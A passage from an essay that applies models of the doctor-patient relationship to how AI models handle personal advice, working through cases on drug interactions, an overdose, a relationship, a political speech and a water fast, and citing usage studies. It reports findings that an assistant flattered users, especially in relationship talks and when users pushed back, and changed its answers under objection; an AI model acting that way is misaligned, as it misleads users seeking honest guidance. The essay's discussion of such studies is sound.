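Requests that depend on values are much rarer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Counting each user once, it found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of the conversations. Over half of these were about health or work.

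Neither study counted requests as narrow as the five discussed below, but some published figures come close. The healthcare figure is from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and the suicide figure is from data OpenAI released in October 2025, as reported by the Australian Psychological Society.

| Request | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|
| Whether two medicines interact | Healthcare: over 5% of ChatGPT messages |
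| An overdose in progress | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people |
| Whether to leave a partner | Relationships: 12% of Claude's guidance conversations, or under 1% of all its conversations |
| Help in arguing a position | Writing of all kinds: 24% of ChatGPT messages |
| A plan for an extreme fast | Health and wellness: 27% of Claude's guidance conversations |

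The rows are not comparable, since some count messages, some conversations and some people. Software did the sorting in both studies, and neither company's users are typical of the public. The ChatGPT figures on writing are also more than a year old. For the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported that the balance between work and other uses on consumer accounts continued to follow earlier trends, and that content creation was among the fastest-growing tasks at work.

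Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, but people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so this was over 300 million messages a week. Some questions that seem factual also involve values. For example, a man who asks about rents in another city may be thinking of leaving his wife.

Even so, a deliberative default seems odd for an assistant. If users ask what they should do in only about one conversation in seventeen, most conversations would need an exception. A defender could reply that the default was only meant for decisions about treatment, and that nobody expects a doctor to deliberate with a patient who asks the way to the X-ray department. An assistant would then need one default for requests for advice and another for everything else.

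### Two medicines and an overdose

A woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for hip pain while taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The informative model fits because she has asked a factual question and nothing suggests a crisis. The assistant can tell her that ibuprofen may raise her blood pressure, and that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys, particularly in people who are older, dehydrated or also taking a diuretic. It should ask whether any of these risk factors apply to her. It should also tell her that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller with lisinopril, and describe the signs of stomach bleeding, which ibuprofen can cause.

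If she replies that paracetamol does nothing for her and only ibuprofen lets her walk, she has to weigh pain against risk, and an assistant following the interpretive model could help her do that.

A cautious developer might want the assistant only to send her to a pharmacist. That is good advice for someone who can reach one, but Anthropic found users who said they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional. The Emanuels might object that the assistant should do more, since they want doctors to recommend and persuade in all health care decisions, including safe ones. The disagreement hardly matters for a question this small, because "Paracetamol is usually safer" already works as a recommendation and few people would dispute the value behind it.

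Another user writes that she swallowed a whole packet of tablets an hour ago and doesn't know what to do. Here the assistant should act as a guardian. It should tell her to call the emergency number now, even if she feels well, because some medicines do serious damage before they cause symptoms. It should also tell her to let anyone else at home know. Questions about what led to this can wait until help is on the way.

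A doctor can treat a patient who has passed out, but an assistant that only exchanges text depends on the user to call for help. Short, calm instructions, given one at a time, are probably more useful to her than a long message full of warnings.

The assistant should treat a possible overdose as an emergency even when it is far from sure that it is one. If the user then explains that she is writing a novel, the assistant has wasted a minute of her time, but if it had wrongly assumed fiction, she might have died. An overdose that happened last year needs a different response, because it is no longer urgent and she may want to work out what she needs now.

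People who believe that a competent adult may end her own life might object to any guardian. But an assistant cannot establish a user's competence from two lines of text, and a user who writes that she doesn't know what to do may well want to live. Soft paternalism is enough to justify telling her to call for help. People disagree more about what a company may do without her consent, such as alerting the police.

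OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its standard by 65% to 80%. OpenAI set that standard itself, and the figure doesn't measure how well users fared.

### Leaving a partner

A man asks whether he should leave his partner of six years. He says she criticises him in front of their friends and has lost interest in everything he cares about. The interpretive model fits best because his question is about values he has not settled, he has no deadline, and leaving would be hard to undo. An earlier Anthropic study also found that people who seek advice about relationships are often at a turning point in their lives, when what they want may well be changing.

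The difficulty is that the assistant hears only his side. Anthropic used software to look for flattery and found it in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Common forms included agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong and helping users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Users also objected to Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all subjects, flattery was twice as common when users pushed back (18% against 9%).

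An interpreter can avoid much of this by interpreting only the person who is present. It can tell the man that he has mentioned feeling small three times, but it has no basis for telling him that his partner despises him. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. One version of Claude changed its answer when the user objected. A later version said that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The later answer relied on what the user had said, so the user could check it against the conversation.

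If the man says he is afraid of her, however, the assistant should say plainly that nobody should have to live in fear of a partner. This is a value judgement, so it belongs to the deliberative model. The assistant should also tell him where to get help and warn him that leaving a violent partner can be dangerous. If the couple have children he has left out of his reasoning, it should ask how his decision would affect them.

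The Emanuels might want the assistant to argue more even in the ordinary case, for instance that six years together are worth a serious attempt at repair. A defender of the informative model would want it to stick to leases and bank accounts because it has heard only one side. The first objection would be persuasive if the assistant knew what the couple had already tried. The second is stronger, but it applies to judgements about the partner, not to what the man himself wants, since he is the best available source on that.

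### A speech and a fast

A town councillor has decided to oppose a new cycle lane and asks for a speech against it. Carrying out a person's choice is part of the informative adviser's job, so the assistant doesn't need to ask whether she has thought hard enough about cyclists. It should write her the best honest speech it can and correct any figure she has got wrong. It can also point out the strongest argument for the lane, because she will have to answer it.

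This is acceptable largely because her opponents will speak at the same meeting. The case would be weaker if she wanted a thousand leaflets for people who would hear no other side, and weaker still if the text made false claims about a named official. If she asked "Am I right about this?", she would be inviting the assistant to deliberate. A letter telling her sister that she never wants to see her again also argues for a position she has already chosen, but it could do lasting harm to both of them. In that case, the assistant could write the letter and suggest that she wait overnight before sending it.

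An assistant that acted like Coghlan and colleagues' Journalist would add the other side to the speech whether or not she asked for it. Veatch would say that professionals may refuse to serve ends they think are wrong. That objection is strong when a speech calls for violence, but if assistants applied it to a speech about cycle lanes, a few companies would be deciding which side of a local dispute gets help.

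The last request is for a day-by-day plan for a three-week water fast. The user says she is healthy and wants to "reset" her body. She has not asked whether this is a good idea. But the risk is grave, partly because eating again after a long fast can upset the body's salts badly enough to stop the heart. She is in no hurry, so there is time to discuss it.

The deliberative model fits this request best. The assistant should ask whether she takes any medicine, is pregnant, or has diabetes or a history of disordered eating. It should tell her that it thinks the plan is bad, explain why, and ask what she hopes to gain, since there may be a safer way to get it. If she still wants to go ahead, it can tell her which symptoms mean she must stop and help her prepare to ask a doctor for supervision. It should not write a schedule for carrying out the plan alone. This refusal is paternalistic, but it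 does not covertly influence her decision, because the assistant tells her about it and gives its reasons.

A soft paternalist of Feinberg's kind would disagree and give her the plan once her choice was informed and voluntary. This is a serious objection, and the best answer is that an assistant can seldom establish either condition from what she types. Others would refuse to discuss the subject at all, for fear of helping someone with an eating disorder. But refusing also withholds the warning about eating again from a person who may start tomorrow.

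The right model would be clear if the details were slightly different. If she wrote with disgust about her body and asked how to hide the fast from her mother, the assistant should treat her judgement as impaired, give no plan or tips, and try to connect her with help. If she wanted to fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan and take her tablets at the right times, she would need only facts.

### A conversation that changes

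The woman with the painful hip shows how quickly the right model can change. After reading the answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, she replies that she has already been taking ibuprofen three times a day for a month. A surgeon has offered her a new hip, but she keeps putting it off because her husband can't manage alone. She has now described a conflict between her own health and his care, so the assistant should stop listing facts and ask what she is most afraid would happen to him while she recovered.

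In her answer she mentions in passing that she has felt light-headed since yesterday and that her stools have turned black. These are signs of bleeding in the stomach. The assistant should immediately stop discussing surgery and tell her to get emergency care and take no more ibuprofen. When she objects that she can't leave her husband, it should ask who could sit with him tonight and suggest that she tell the ambulance crew he is there. It should not go back to weighing his needs against hers.

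A sudden change from sympathetic questions to orders can seem like a fault in the software, so the assistant should explain in a sentence that what she has just described is more urgent than the decision about her hip. If she writes again a week later, recovering and still undecided about the operation, the assistant has to go back to asking questions, because it has no more authority over that choice than it had before.

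This also happens more slowly, over the course of an illness. For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep four-week diaries of how they used language models. The patients used them to negotiate decisions with their doctors, prepare for appointments, understand medical terms and feel less alone, and the mix of uses shifted as their needs changed. These four uses do not match the Emanuels' models, and 25 diaries cannot show how common each pattern is. But the shifts make it unlikely that a style fixed on the first day would suit a patient throughout.

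### Who should choose

Zohny and colleagues, who had GPT-4 play a doctor in each of the four styles, suggest letting patients choose the style. They argue that anyone who cares about running her own life has a reason to want a say in how advisers talk to her. Doctors may lack the time or skill to change styles on request, but software can do it immediately. A patient who doesn't know which style she prefers can try each one. The researchers also describe a style beyond these four, which plays devil's advocate against the patient's own view, on the theory that people may tolerate this better from a machine than from their doctor.

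Zohny and colleagues also warn that people may choose the style that confirms what they already believe. Someone who trusts her own judgement might pick the informative style and never hear her assumptions challenged. A hesitant patient might pick the paternalistic or deliberative style and become more dependent on being told what to do. They point out that the present system offers some protection because patients cannot choose how their doctors talk, so chance exposes them to several approaches over the years.

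They reply that it is hard to believe patients should have to adapt to whatever style their doctor has. Leaving the style to chance is also unfair, since people with little health knowledge or from marginalised communities may find it hardest to cope with the variety. Software could instead explain the trade-offs of each style before the patient chooses, and they built a version of ChatGPT to do so.

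A patient who sees one family doctor for twenty years gets one style, and a patient who dislikes being challenged can leave, so the lottery of clinicians' styles never protected patients much. The first example isn't quite a case against choice either. An informative adviser owes the patient all the relevant facts, including those that contradict her beliefs, so an assistant that left a false belief alone would be doing the informative job badly. She would miss only a challenge to her values, which she chose not to have.

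The proposed remedy is weaker than the reply. In the experiments on flattery, many people who had tried other chatbots still chose the flattering one. Explaining the risks might have changed some minds, but people often enjoy things they know are risky. The effect on a user's views may depend on whether she talks to anyone else. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional. The share who had such support could be much higher, because others may not have mentioned it.

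Letting users choose the model therefore seems right, within limits. An assistant should still tell a user who prefers "just the facts" to call an ambulance when one is needed, and it should still correct an error when a user prefers encouragement. The executive can ask to keep control while still getting help with his values, and the family-centred patient can ask for a summary to discuss with her relatives. Many users will never state a preference, so the assistant will use its default model with them.

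People can also choose in advance how the assistant should respond later. A woman who has left a violent man may ask the assistant to argue with her if she ever talks about going back. Her request expresses a second-order desire, which gives the assistant a better reason to argue than a rule from its maker would. If she returns a month later and says she misses him, the assistant should remind her of her request and argue against going back. If she tells it to stop, it should stop arguing but still make sure she knows whom to call if he threatens her.
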